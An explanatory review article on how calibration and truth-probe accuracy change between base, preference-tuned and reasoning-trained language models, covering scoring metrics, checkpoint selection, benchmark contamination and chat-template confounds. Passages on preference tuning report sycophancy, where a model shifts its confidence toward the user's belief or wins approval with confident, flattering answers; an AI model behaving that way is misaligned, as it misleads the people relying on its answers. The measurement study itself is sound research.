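# Comparing calibration and truth-probe accuracy across base, preference-tuned and reasoning-trained language models: measurement confounds and what survives them

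## What is being compared: training stages, calibration and truth probes

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers train the model in stages, and after any stage they can save its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A saved set of weights is called a checkpoint. To measure a stage's effect, researchers run the checkpoints from before and after it on the same test and compare the scores. The score is often accuracy, but two others bear more closely on honesty and self-knowledge. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence in its answers matches how often those answers are right. Truth-probe accuracy is how often a simple classifier correctly labels statements as true or false based on the network's internal activity.

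### From base model to reasoning model

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token in web pages, books and code. Training minimizes the cross-entropy, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The resulting base model does little besides continue text. Given an exam question, it may answer it or write more exam questions.

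Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss as pretraining but applies it to example conversations or worked solutions, so it still trains the model to assign high probability to the tokens in existing text.

Preference tuning trains a language model to produce answers that judges like. The judges, who may be people or a model standing in for them, compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate reward model to predict these judgments and then adjust the language model, often with an algorithm called PPO, so that its answers score higher. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

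Reasoning training, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), uses problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes out its working and a final answer, and is rewarded if the final answer is correct. GRPO, a common algorithm, scores several attempts at the same problem relative to each other. Some models that reason at length never went through this stage. Developers trained these distilled models only to imitate another model's reasoning traces, using the SFT loss. Post-training means all training after pretraining.

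The change of objective gives a reason to expect calibration to change. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the argument with a model that is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them. With two possible answers, lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce its cross-entropy loss from 0.696 to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss. They assume, with partial theoretical support, that pretraining finds the adjustments that are easy to learn.

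A reward for correct answers instead pushes the model toward certainty. If the model picks the better answer with probability *p*, and that answer is right 60% of the time, its expected reward is 0.6*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*), or 0.4 + 0.2*p*. This rises from 0.52 at *p* = 0.6 to 0.60 at *p* = 1. Developers often add a penalty for drifting far from the earlier checkpoint, which weakens the push. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) also argues on theoretical grounds that SFT produces calibrated confidence, while PPO, GRPO and DPO produce overconfidence. Nakkiran and colleagues are more cautious, since their theory gives no reason to expect calibration after RLHF, DPO or RLVR but does not rule it out.

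### Confidence, calibration and the scores that summarize them

Confidence is the probability a model gives its answer. Researchers can read it from token probabilities, from how often repeated samples agree, or from a figure the model states. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn against treating token probabilities and stated figures as interchangeable, since a model can be well calibrated on one and badly on the other. Multiple-choice questions are the simplest case, because the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D right after the question are the model's confidence in each option.

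*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines a model as perfectly calibrated if, for every *p* between 0 and 1, a fraction *p* of the answers it gives with confidence *p* are correct. No finite test can check every value of *p*, so researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. Points on the diagonal indicate calibration, and points below it indicate overconfidence.

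Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. With *n* answers in *M* bins, where |*B*ₘ| is the number of answers in bin *m*,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Take 100 answers and three bins of equal width:

| Confidence bin | Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
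| 0 to 1/3 | 10 | 0.30 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 30 | 0.50 | 15 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 60 | 0.90 | 45 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

The ECE is 0.01 + 0 + 0.09 = 0.10. Most of it comes from the top bin, where the model is overconfident. The model is underconfident in the bottom bin, but because the formula takes absolute values, that gap adds to the total instead of partly offsetting the overconfidence. ECE estimates also have a statistical bias that depends on the number of bins and answers.

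The Brier score, which doesn't use bins, is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only ranking. Applied to confidence, it is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

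These scores can disagree about the same answers. Suppose every answer in the example has exactly its bin's average confidence, and consider two changes to those confidences that leave the answers alone:

| Confidences | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.10 | 0.226 | 0.65 |
| 0.90 lowered to 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.213 | 0.65 |
| 0.64 for every answer | 0 | 0.230 | 0.50 |

Lowering the top confidences nearly removes the calibration error without changing how the answers rank by confidence. Assigning every answer a confidence of 0.64, the overall accuracy, gives an ECE of zero, but the confidence then can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A claim that a training stage "damaged calibration" therefore needs to name the score used.

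### What a truth probe measures

A truth probe uses a model's activations, rather than its answers, to predict whether a statement is true. Activations are the lists of numbers that each layer produces for each token as the model processes a statement such as "Lyon is in France". A researcher collects statements labeled true or false, runs them through a checkpoint, and records the activations at one layer and token, often the last token. If **h** is that list, a linear probe computes **w**·**h** + *b*, a weighted sum plus a constant, and a logistic function turns the result into a probability that the statement is true. For example, a result of 1.2 becomes a probability of 0.77, so the probe classifies the statement as true. Training the probe adjusts only **w** and *b* and leaves the language model's weights fixed.

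A probe weighs thousands of activations but may be trained on only a few hundred statements, so it can fit its training set by chance. Its accuracy is therefore measured as the share it classifies correctly of held-out statements, which were not used in training. If half of those statements are true, guessing gives 50%. A probe that gets 170 of 200 right has an accuracy of 85%, with a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. Researchers sometimes also report AUROC, which does not depend on the chosen cutoff between "true" and "false".

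Held-out accuracy depends heavily on how much the held-out items differ from the training items. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, added a classifier to a model with 52 billion parameters (weights) and trained it to predict whether the model would answer a given question correctly. The classifier was not strictly a truth probe, because it judged questions rather than statements and the whole model was updated along with it. Trained on trivia, it reached an AUROC of 0.864 on held-out trivia questions but only 0.606 on a task of supplying a passage's last word. When the training set also included that task, the AUROC on it rose to 0.853. A truth probe tested on statements much like its training statements may likewise have learned something that does not carry over to other kinds of statements.

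### Truth or acceptance

Researchers use comparisons between training stages as evidence about whether training makes a model track what is true or what people would accept as true.

There is a fair case that calibration, truth probes and post-training all track truth. A model whose answers are right nine times in ten when it gives them 90% confidence must carry information about which answers are right, and a probe that works on unfamiliar kinds of statement has picked up something those statements share. Reasoning training rewards only answers that pass a check, and human judges tend to prefer correct answers when they can recognize them. If this account is complete, a rise in ECE after post-training is a fault in how the model turns its information into probabilities, and the information is intact.

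One reason to think models track what people accept, rather than what is true, is that people write the answer keys and the labels. Kadavath and colleagues describe their question as one about correctness "according to accepted truth in the wider world (i.e. according to humans)". A model that had learned only what well-informed people believe would score almost the same on most tests as one that had learned what is true. Preference tuning then rewards approval, which a confident or flattering answer can win without being right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point to sycophancy, where a model shifts its confidence toward the user's belief, as one way RLHF can do harm. On this view, worse calibration after preference tuning is a symptom of a change in what the model tracks.

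The two readings predict different results only where the truth differs from common opinion. Kadavath and colleagues found that their large base models were well calibrated even on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions, provided the models could see the answer options. This counts somewhat against a pure acceptance reading, although a calibrated model can still choose the misconception fairly often, as long as its confidence is low when it does.

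### How the common view took shape

The common view that base models are well calibrated and that post-training worsens their calibration is fairly recent. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) tested the earlier models T5, BART and GPT-2 on question answering and found their probabilities poorly calibrated.

Two years later, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported a different result. They tested base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on large collections of multiple-choice questions, including MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions across many subjects. The largest models were well calibrated when the options were labeled with letters and the model answered with a letter. Calibration generally improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples. It also depended on the question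 format. Replacing one option with "none of the above" reduced both accuracy and calibration, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

The same paper includes a quick experiment on models after RLHF, which looked very poorly calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues then applied a temperature of 2.5, which means dividing the scores behind the probabilities by 2.5 before converting them. In a choice between two options, this turns 95% into about 76%, and it never changes which option is ranked higher. The same temperature largely repaired calibration on three different evaluations. For those models, at least, RLHF seems to have made the probabilities too extreme without disrupting their order. Kadavath and colleagues add that more intensive reinforcement learning might damage calibration in ways that temperature cannot fix.

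The best-known evidence is a pair of plots in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, both based on the same subset of MMLU. The pretrained checkpoint has an ECE of 0.007, and the post-trained checkpoint has an ECE of 0.074, roughly ten times as high. The plots include the model's confidence in all four answer options, whereas Kadavath and colleagues compute multiple-choice ECE from the top option alone, so the figures in the two papers are not directly comparable.

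Later work on models with public weights, which let outsiders test several training stages of the same model, mostly also finds that preference tuning worsens calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B, estimating confidence from 50 sampled answers per question. The version trained with SFT and then DPO was significantly miscalibrated, while the base model and the SFT-only version were better calibrated. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports marked overconfidence in a version of Llama-3.1-8B after DPO. By 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense treated this common view as settled. They also checked the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them. The evidence for the view therefore comes heavily from older models and small open ones.

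### What a confound is

A confound is a difference between two cases, other than the one under study, that could produce the observed result by itself. Suppose a researcher gives a base model a question as plain text, ending in "Answer:", and gives the preference-tuned checkpoint the same question inside its chat template, the special tokens and role labels that mark user and assistant turns. The base model's ECE is 0.03 and the tuned model's is 0.12. Because the checkpoints differ in both their weights and their prompts, the researcher cannot tell from these two results how much each contributed to the difference of 0.09. If the tuned checkpoint scored 0.04 on the plain text, tuning would have raised ECE by only 0.01 on that prompt, and the other 0.08 would appear only when the template was added.

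Changing the prompt can change a model's calibration even when its weights stay fixed, as in the "none of the above" result and the gain from adding solved examples. *DiCal* (2026), which proposes a method for correcting post-trained models' confidence, also compares calibration errors for Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU under different instructions. The captions of the GPT-4 plots name the test set but not the prompt given to either checkpoint.

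## Choosing checkpoints and uncontaminated test items

Model names are a poor guide to choosing checkpoints for a comparison between training stages, because developers apply the same label, such as "base", "instruct" or "reasoning", to models with quite different training histories. The choice of test questions also matters, because a checkpoint trained on them can look more accurate, and often better calibrated, than it would on new ones.

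### What "base", "instruct" and "reasoning" cover

Strictly, a base model has learned only from ordinary text, but many recent ones have also trained on instruction-like data. This data tends to enter during midtraining, a shorter run on selected data with which developers now often end pretraining. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that midtraining for OLMo 2, a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI, included the instruction collection FLAN and problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math. For OLMo 2's successor, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes deliberately adding instruction data and thinking traces (reasoning written out before an answer) to midtraining to prepare the model for post-training. Comparing the successor's base checkpoint with its SFT checkpoint therefore measures the effect of more example conversations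 on a model that has already trained on some.

The choice of pretraining checkpoint used as the "base" also matters. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracks when a model learns to perform different tasks that test the same facts. The model could complete a factual sentence after 70,000 training steps and answer multiple-choice questions after 99,000. It could not judge whether a statement was true until the checkpoint after long-context training, a late part of pretraining in which the model learns to handle long inputs. A researcher who used an earlier checkpoint as the base would wrongly credit post-training with an ability the model gained during pretraining.

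An "instruct" release usually includes several training stages. OLMo 2 Instruct and Olmo 3 Instruct both went through SFT, DPO and RLVR, so the difference between base and instruct combines the effects of three stages, which can be in opposite directions. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured how many dimensions a model's activations effectively use. SFT and DPO increased the number and RLVR reduced it, which a comparison of only the base and final models would not show.

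"Reasoning" models include both those trained with RLVR and those distilled from other models. The results table in *Olmo 3* has a column for "DS-R1 32B", a Qwen model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on traces from its much larger R1. Comparing this model with its base measures the effect of SFT on reasoning traces and gives no direct evidence about RLVR. Ettinger and colleagues note that Qwen 3 32B, a close competitor of their own model, has no released base, so it can't be compared in this way.

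Hybrid models can use the same weights to answer directly or think first, depending on a setting. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) compared the stated confidence of five models labeled "reasoning" and six labeled "chat". Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 were in the reasoning group, but they scored 42% and 45% on logic puzzles from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test. Those scores are much closer to those of most of the chat models (29% to 38%) than to those of the other reasoning models (95% to 97%). Gemini 2.5 Flash was in the chat group and scored 97%. The Claude models probably ran with thinking off and Gemini with it on, since those are their defaults.

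The grouping affects the calibration result. On the paper's life-expectancy test, mean ECE is 0.037 for the reasoning group and 0.150 for the chat group. Moving those three models to the other group changes the means to 0.046 and 0.129, which reduces the difference by about a quarter.

It also helps to check that two checkpoints differ. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, tracked probes across the public checkpoints of Pythia, a suite of models built for studying pretraining, and had to drop the 2.8-billion-parameter model because of duplicate weights. Comparing file checksums before testing would catch this.

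### What the stage-by-stage releases allow

Fully open releases remove much of this guesswork. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a release that includes the weights, the full training data and thousands of intermediate checkpoints. OLMo 2's post-training follows Tülu 3, an earlier recipe from the same institute, whose stages are also public for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Olmo 3 offers several model lines that start from one base model. Ettinger and colleagues also name Apertus, a Swiss model family, among the releases that publish their data along with the weights.

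| Release | Post-training | What a researcher can compare |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | SFT, DPO, RLVR | Each stage with the one before it, and many points in pretraining |
| Tülu 3 | SFT, DPO, RLVR | Each post-training stage, on a base whose training data is not public |
| Olmo 3 Think | SFT, DPO, RLVR, with thinking traces | Each stage of a reasoning model |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | SFT, DPO, RLVR, without thinking traces | The same methods aimed at short, direct answers |
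| Olmo 3 RL-Zero | RLVR only | Reasoning training applied straight to the base |
| Apertus | Instruct version | Before and after post-training, with open data |

The RL-Zero line starts RLVR directly from the base model, with separate runs for math, code, instruction following and a general mix. In the Think line, RLVR follows SFT and DPO, so its effect might depend on them. Ettinger and colleagues removed overlaps between the RL-Zero training problems and the pretraining and midtraining data. If calibration worsened during RLVR in both lines, that would be decent evidence that SFT and DPO were not responsible.

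These contrasts are still observational because each method needs its own kind of training data, so the data and the objective change together. If ECE rises from 0.05 after SFT to 0.09 after DPO, the cause could be the preference objective, or it could be the topics or style of the preferred responses. Comparing RL-Zero with Think doesn't separate the effects of data and objective either, because their training problems also differ.

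Each stage also has only one final checkpoint, which was not chosen at random. Ettinger and colleagues ran each post-training stage several times with different learning rates and other settings, and for the 32-billion-parameter base they merged two midtraining runs. We cannot tell from a single released checkpoint how much another run of the same recipe would have differed. The ladders can show at which stage calibration changed, but identifying the cause requires training one model by several methods on the same data.

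### Training on the test task

Midtraining data can distort a comparison even when it contains no test question. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, use "training on the test task" to mean practices that bring training closer to the tasks in a benchmark. Examples are adding instruction data to pretraining, or choosing the data mix by its effect on benchmark scores. They consider these practices legitimate, or at least unavoidable, and study how they affect comparisons.

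Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models, from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and GSM8K. They split the models at November 2023, roughly when developers' reports began to mention preparing models for benchmark tasks during training. For the same amount of pretraining compute, the newer models scored 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 math examples for GSM8K. When they retested the models, the newer models' advantage was small and statistically insignificant. As a check, they fine-tuned one copy of each older model on this data. The fine-tuned copies outperformed the unmodified ones by a margin similar to the original gap between newer and older models.

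Leaked MMLU questions are unlikely to explain the newer models' lead on MMLU. That lead vanished when the researchers scored the models by the probability of each answer's full text. Under the same scoring, the newer models had no significant lead on two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag. When the researchers rewrote the ARC and HellaSwag items as lettered multiple-choice questions, a lead about as large as the one on MMLU appeared. The newer models seem to have been better at answering lettered questions without knowing much more.

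These points about accuracy also apply to calibration when researchers measure confidence from the probabilities of the answer letters. A base model with little training on lettered questions may spread its probability across the letters almost regardless of what it has learned about the subject, or it may favor A. Identical SFT could then appear to change calibration greatly in that model's family but very little in a family whose base model had already trained on the format during midtraining.

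Fine-tuning all models equally before the test is sensible when comparing model families. It is riskier when comparing training stages, because the extra training alters the checkpoints being compared and may erase the effects of the stage being studied. With OLMo 2 or Olmo 3, a gentler option is to test the checkpoint from before midtraining alongside the final base model to see how much of the change had already happened before post-training.

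### How test items reach each stage

Contamination in the narrower sense means that the training data contain test items or near-copies of them. *BAITBENCH* (2026) lists the known routes: direct ingestion, paraphrases that string matching misses, and training sets derived from benchmarks. In pretraining, the items come from web pages and code repositories that store problems next to their solutions. An SFT set may contain a benchmark question with a worked solution, often written by another model, while RLVR needs only the question and a checkable answer.

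Work on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models suggests that the effect of a test item leaked in pretraining doesn't cancel out of a before-and-after difference, even though every later checkpoint inherits the item. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a public set of 500 math problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing 40% exactly for 54.6% of the problems and reached the right answer for 53.6%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a version of LiveMathBench from May 2025, after Qwen2.5 came out, the Qwen model's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

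Wu and colleagues then trained the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning with deliberately useless rewards. On MATH-500, random rewards and even rewards for common wrong answers raised Qwen's accuracy noticeably, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained little or got worse. On freshly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards brought steady gains. Reinforcement learning seems to have made it easier for Qwen to produce answers it had already memorized. A researcher who compared the checkpoints on MATH-500 alone could mistake that for better reasoning.

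Their explanation implies that training with random rewards can raise confidence more on memorized items than on fresh ones. GRPO, the algorithm they used, limits how far training can move a token's probability from its previous value, here to 20% either way. When rewards are random, the average effect is to push the probability back whenever it crosses a limit. A token at 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, so the pushes balance. A token at 0.85 has limits of 0.68 and 1.02, and no probability can reach 1.02, so the only push is upward. Memorized answers tend to start with high probabilities, so they are more likely to get this one-sided push.

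Novelty may not explain the whole contrast between the arithmetic problems and MATH-500. The arithmetic problems also contain no words to interpret, and Wu and colleagues scored them with a graded reward because exact matches on long decimals were too rare. Neither difference affects the partial-question test, though, and it is hard to see how a model could complete half of the problems exactly without having seen them before.

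Leaks during post-training affect only later checkpoints. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with and without half of the questions from six benchmarks. Including the questions in SFT raised accuracy by 8.8 points on average. Including them in a short reinforcement learning run made no significant difference, though a longer run might. A leak in the SFT data can therefore cause a jump in accuracy at the stage boundary a researcher wants to study.

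### What memorized items do to calibration scores

A checkpoint that answers every fresh item with a confidence of 0.75 and gets 60% of them right has an overconfidence gap (mean confidence minus accuracy) of 0.15. If 20% of the test instead consists of memorized items, which the checkpoint answers correctly with a confidence of 1, accuracy becomes 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.68 and mean confidence becomes 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.80. The gap falls to 0.12, although the checkpoint's accuracy and confidence on fresh items are unchanged. In general, a share *m* of such memorized items multiplies the gap by 1 − *m*.

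| Score | Fresh items only | 20% memorized |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Mean confidence | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Overconfidence gap | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Brier score | 0.263 | 0.210 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.65 |

The effect on AUROC is the most misleading. On fresh items, the model's confidence is unrelated to whether its answers are right, so AUROC on those items alone is 0.5. Including the memorized items raises it to 0.65, because the model answers all of them correctly and with the highest confidence.

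If the memorized items were in the SFT data, a researcher would report that SFT cut overconfidence by a fifth. Contamination can also hide a real increase in overconfidence. If the gap on fresh items rose from 0.12 before SFT to 0.15 after it, the contaminated test would give 0.12 both times.

The example assumes that memorization doesn't affect fresh items, but it may. Wang and colleagues found that contaminated reasoning models were also more confident on unseen items resembling those they had trained on. If confidence on the fresh items rose to 0.80 with accuracy still at 0.60, the overall gap would be 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.16, slightly worse than with no contamination, so the direction of the error can vary too.

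There is little direct evidence on contamination and calibration. Some comes from the life-expectancy test by Michael and colleagues mentioned above. Given a person's sex and current age, the model guesses the age at death and states how sure it is that the guess falls within a certain number of years of the true age. The true probabilities come from public US life tables, which many models have probably seen. The researchers had a language model check all 8,261 responses for signs of specific figures from the tables. It found strong evidence in 22% of responses overall, ranging from none of GPT-4o's to 71.5% of DeepSeek-R1's.

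Keeping only the responses with no such signs moved mean ECE from 0.037 to 0.044 for the reasoning group and from 0.150 to 0.133 for the chat group. The groups still differed, but the samples were small, with only 45 responses left for DeepSeek-R1, 36 for o3 and 35 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The remaining questions also differed between models. For Llama-3.1-70B, ECE halved while the average score rose from 54% to 66%, which suggests that the screen left it with easier questions. It is also debatable whether recalling a life table is a flaw in an answer about life expectancy.

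### Finding clean items

Current tests that use a model's own probabilities are not good enough to filter memorized items out of public benchmarks. Shi and colleagues tried 18 of them on OLMo 2, whose training data is known, after matching the seen and unseen texts for wording and length. The best reached an average AUROC of 0.68. In *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that existing tests perform close to chance on items a model saw only in reinforcement learning. Most of those tests look for text with unusually high probability, but reinforcement learning does not train a model to reproduce a given text. Tao and colleagues propose a test that does better, which prompts the model for a second, different solution and checks whether it follows the same path again. But a filter that works better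 for some training stages than for others would add another confound to the comparison.

Items written after the training cutoff are the simplest alternative. The relevant cutoff is the latest one for any checkpoint in the comparison, including its post-training data, which is often newer than its pretraining data. Fresh sets tend to be small. The 2025 AIME, a US math competition, has 30 problems, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Items published as new can also be reused old ones, and new items can be harder or easier than the benchmark they replace.

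Sorting models by date works badly as an alternative to sorting test items by date. Xiao and Cheng (2026) tried it with 12 models in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* and found that 9 of 11 benchmarks had no model old enough to serve as a clean reference. With 69 models, the sign of the estimated effect of exposure to GSM8K depended on how they averaged it.

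Unpublished items avoid the problem of dates. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses 200 private multiple-choice questions to score stated confidence, and Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, used chat messages that students had written for the study. However, other researchers can't inspect unpublished items or repeat the test. Sending private questions to a company's servers may also expose them, but researchers can avoid this by running open-weight checkpoints on their own machines.

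With open training data, a researcher can search for the test items directly. Shi and colleagues cut each candidate text into overlapping runs of 13 tokens and discarded it if 20% or more of the runs occurred anywhere in the training data. The search has to cover every training stage. For OLMo 2 it also has to cover every model size, because the SFT and DPO data differ between sizes. It still misses paraphrases, and most models can't be searched this way. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that most developers publish no figures on overlap between training and test data, and that outsiders cannot compute them without the data.

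Rewriting the items takes little effort and works for closed models. Xiao and Cheng checked the method on Llama-2 models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. These models were more accurate on the original wording than on a paraphrase, and the gap was 18.7 percentage points larger than in clean models. Models trained only on the legitimate training set showed no such advantage. The method failed when models had been trained on paraphrased test questions, but newly written equivalents of the questions caught those cases.

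Paraphrasing can also change an item's difficulty. On HellaSwag, even uncontaminated models scored about 0.21 lower on the paraphrases, and a harder test can by itself make a model look more overconfident. Rewriting an item also does not always prevent a model from recalling the original. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) reports that models often did better on altered items than on the originals, possibly because leftover cues triggered recall.

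Xiao and Cheng also found that the rankings of 47 public models on original and paraphrased items correlated at 0.997, with no model moving more than three places. This is somewhat reassuring, because contamination appears to have raised most scores by similar amounts. But the models vary so much in ability that a few points rarely change their order, whereas a comparison between training stages depends on the size of the difference. Most of the models also come from the Llama 3 and Qwen1.5 generation, before reasoning training became common.

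The smallest accuracy effect their method can reliably detect is between 0.034 and 0.050. In the worked example, an effect of 0.05 corresponds to one memorized item in eight. Memorization at that rate would reduce the overconfidence gap only from 0.15 to 0.13, but it would raise AUROC from 0.50 to 0.60. Undetected contamination therefore matters fairly little for a reported change in overconfidence, but much more for a claim that a training stage taught the model to recognize its own mistakes.

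For open models, the safest design is probably to write new items, search every stage's training data for them, and give the same items to every checkpoint. Public benchmarks are still useful for comparison. If a difference between stages appears on the public items but not on new items of similar difficulty, memorization is the first explanation to suspect.

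## Separating the effect of the chat template from the effect of training

Researchers usually give each checkpoint its native format, which is plain text for the base model and the chat template for the tuned one. This creates the confound described earlier. A template marks the turns, puts the answer in the assistant's turn, and may add a default system message. Any of these can shift the probability of an answer letter.

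A native comparison can even get the direction of a change wrong. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) put questions such as "What does it feel like to be you?" to eight pairs of small open models and had another model check the replies for claims of feelings or other inner experience. When the base and tuned models saw the same plain text, such claims appeared in 5.5% of the base models' replies and 15% of the tuned models' replies. When the tuned models were prompted in their chat template, the figure fell to 1%, so a native comparison would suggest that training suppressed these claims.

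### The two-by-two design

To separate the two changes, a researcher can test both sets of weights on both prompts. Suppose the four ECEs are:

| | Plain text | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Tuned model | 0.08 | 0.12 |

The native comparison finds a rise from 0.03 to 0.12. One way to split it is to go through the tuned model on plain text:

$$E_{\text{tuned, template}} - E_{\text{base, plain}} = (E_{\text{tuned, plain}} - E_{\text{base, plain}}) + (E_{\text{tuned, template}} - E_{\text{tuned, plain}})$$

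This calculation attributes 0.05 to training and 0.04 to the template. An equally valid calculation goes through the base model in the template and attributes the entire 0.09 to training. A same-prompt contrast compares two checkpoints on an identical input string, and the table contains two, one for each column. They differ here because the template affects only the tuned model. Statisticians call this kind of difference an interaction.

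Both answers are correct. Template tokens carry little meaning until post-training teaches a model what usually follows them, so the template may well affect the tuned model only because of training. The 0.04 is the part of the change that appears only when the template is present.

### Six model pairs on MMLU

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on calibration. It tests a smaller and a larger model from each of three families, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, in three conditions: the base model on plain text, the tuned model on the same plain text, and the tuned model in its chat template. "Tuned" here covers each developer's whole post-training, so the results can't isolate the effect of any one stage. Confidence is the probability the model assigns to each answer letter right after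 "Answer:". The ECE uses ten bins and counts all four options of every MMLU question, as the GPT-4 plots do.

The last three columns below come from subtracting the published ECEs.

| Model | Base, plain | Tuned, plain | Tuned, template | Rise with training | Rise with template | Template's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 0.051 | 0.049 | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 0.022 | 0.029 | 57% |
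| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 0.197 | 0.002 | 1% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 0.074 | 0.024 | 24% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 0.322 | 0.038 | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 0.120 | 0.023 | 16% |
| Mean | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 | 0.131 | 0.027 | 17% |

On average, training raised ECE by 0.131 and the template added 0.027. Training raised ECE in all six pairs even when the prompt was identical, so the template can't fully explain the common view that post-training harms calibration. A drop in accuracy doesn't explain the increase either, since training raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points.

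The models vary widely around these averages. Gemma 3 4B accounts for about two-fifths of the total rise with training, and the median rise is 9.7 points. The template makes little difference for Qwen3 4B. For the two Llama models, a native comparison gives about twice the rise that training produces on plain text. Llama 3.1 8B is often used in this kind of research, so a good deal of published work may overstate the effect of training in the same way.

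The template's share also depends on which score is used. For Llama 3.1 70B, the Brier score rose from 0.1232 to 0.1413 with training, then to 0.1425 when the template was added. The template therefore accounts for 6% of the increase in Brier score, compared with 57% for ECE.

The smaller template effects may be noise, because the test seems to have been small. Fifteen of the 18 accuracies in this experiment are whole multiples of 1/285, which suggests a test of 285 questions, five for each of MMLU's 57 subjects. The template effects also include a change of wording, from a plain prompt that introduces "a multiple-choice question (with answer)" to an instruction to answer the question. The change of wording doesn't affect the rise with training, because both checkpoints were given the same plain prompt.

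Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues repeated the test with other ways of reading confidence. One of them, P(True), measures the probability a model gives to the token "true" when prompted to judge whether a proposed answer is correct. With this method, training raised mean ECE from 0.096 to 0.272, and the template raised it slightly further, to 0.288. But the template lowered ECE in three of the six tuned models, from 0.280 to 0.233 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.234 to 0.194 for Qwen3 30B, and from 0.227 to 0.214 for Qwen3 4B.

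### Whose turn the answer is in

The template's effect varies partly because a template also marks who is speaking. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues proposed that tuned models have an "ownership bias", meaning more confidence in an answer presented as their own. To test this, they kept the template but changed whose message contained the answer. In one version, the assistant gives the answer and the user then asks how sure the model is. In the other, the user's message contains the question, the answer and the request for confidence. They tested both versions with each of the four answer options.

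| How confidence was read | Extra confidence in the assistant's turn | Extra ECE |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.158 | 0.098 |
| Stated percentage | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| Verbal label, "very low" to "very high" | 0.268 | 0.261 |

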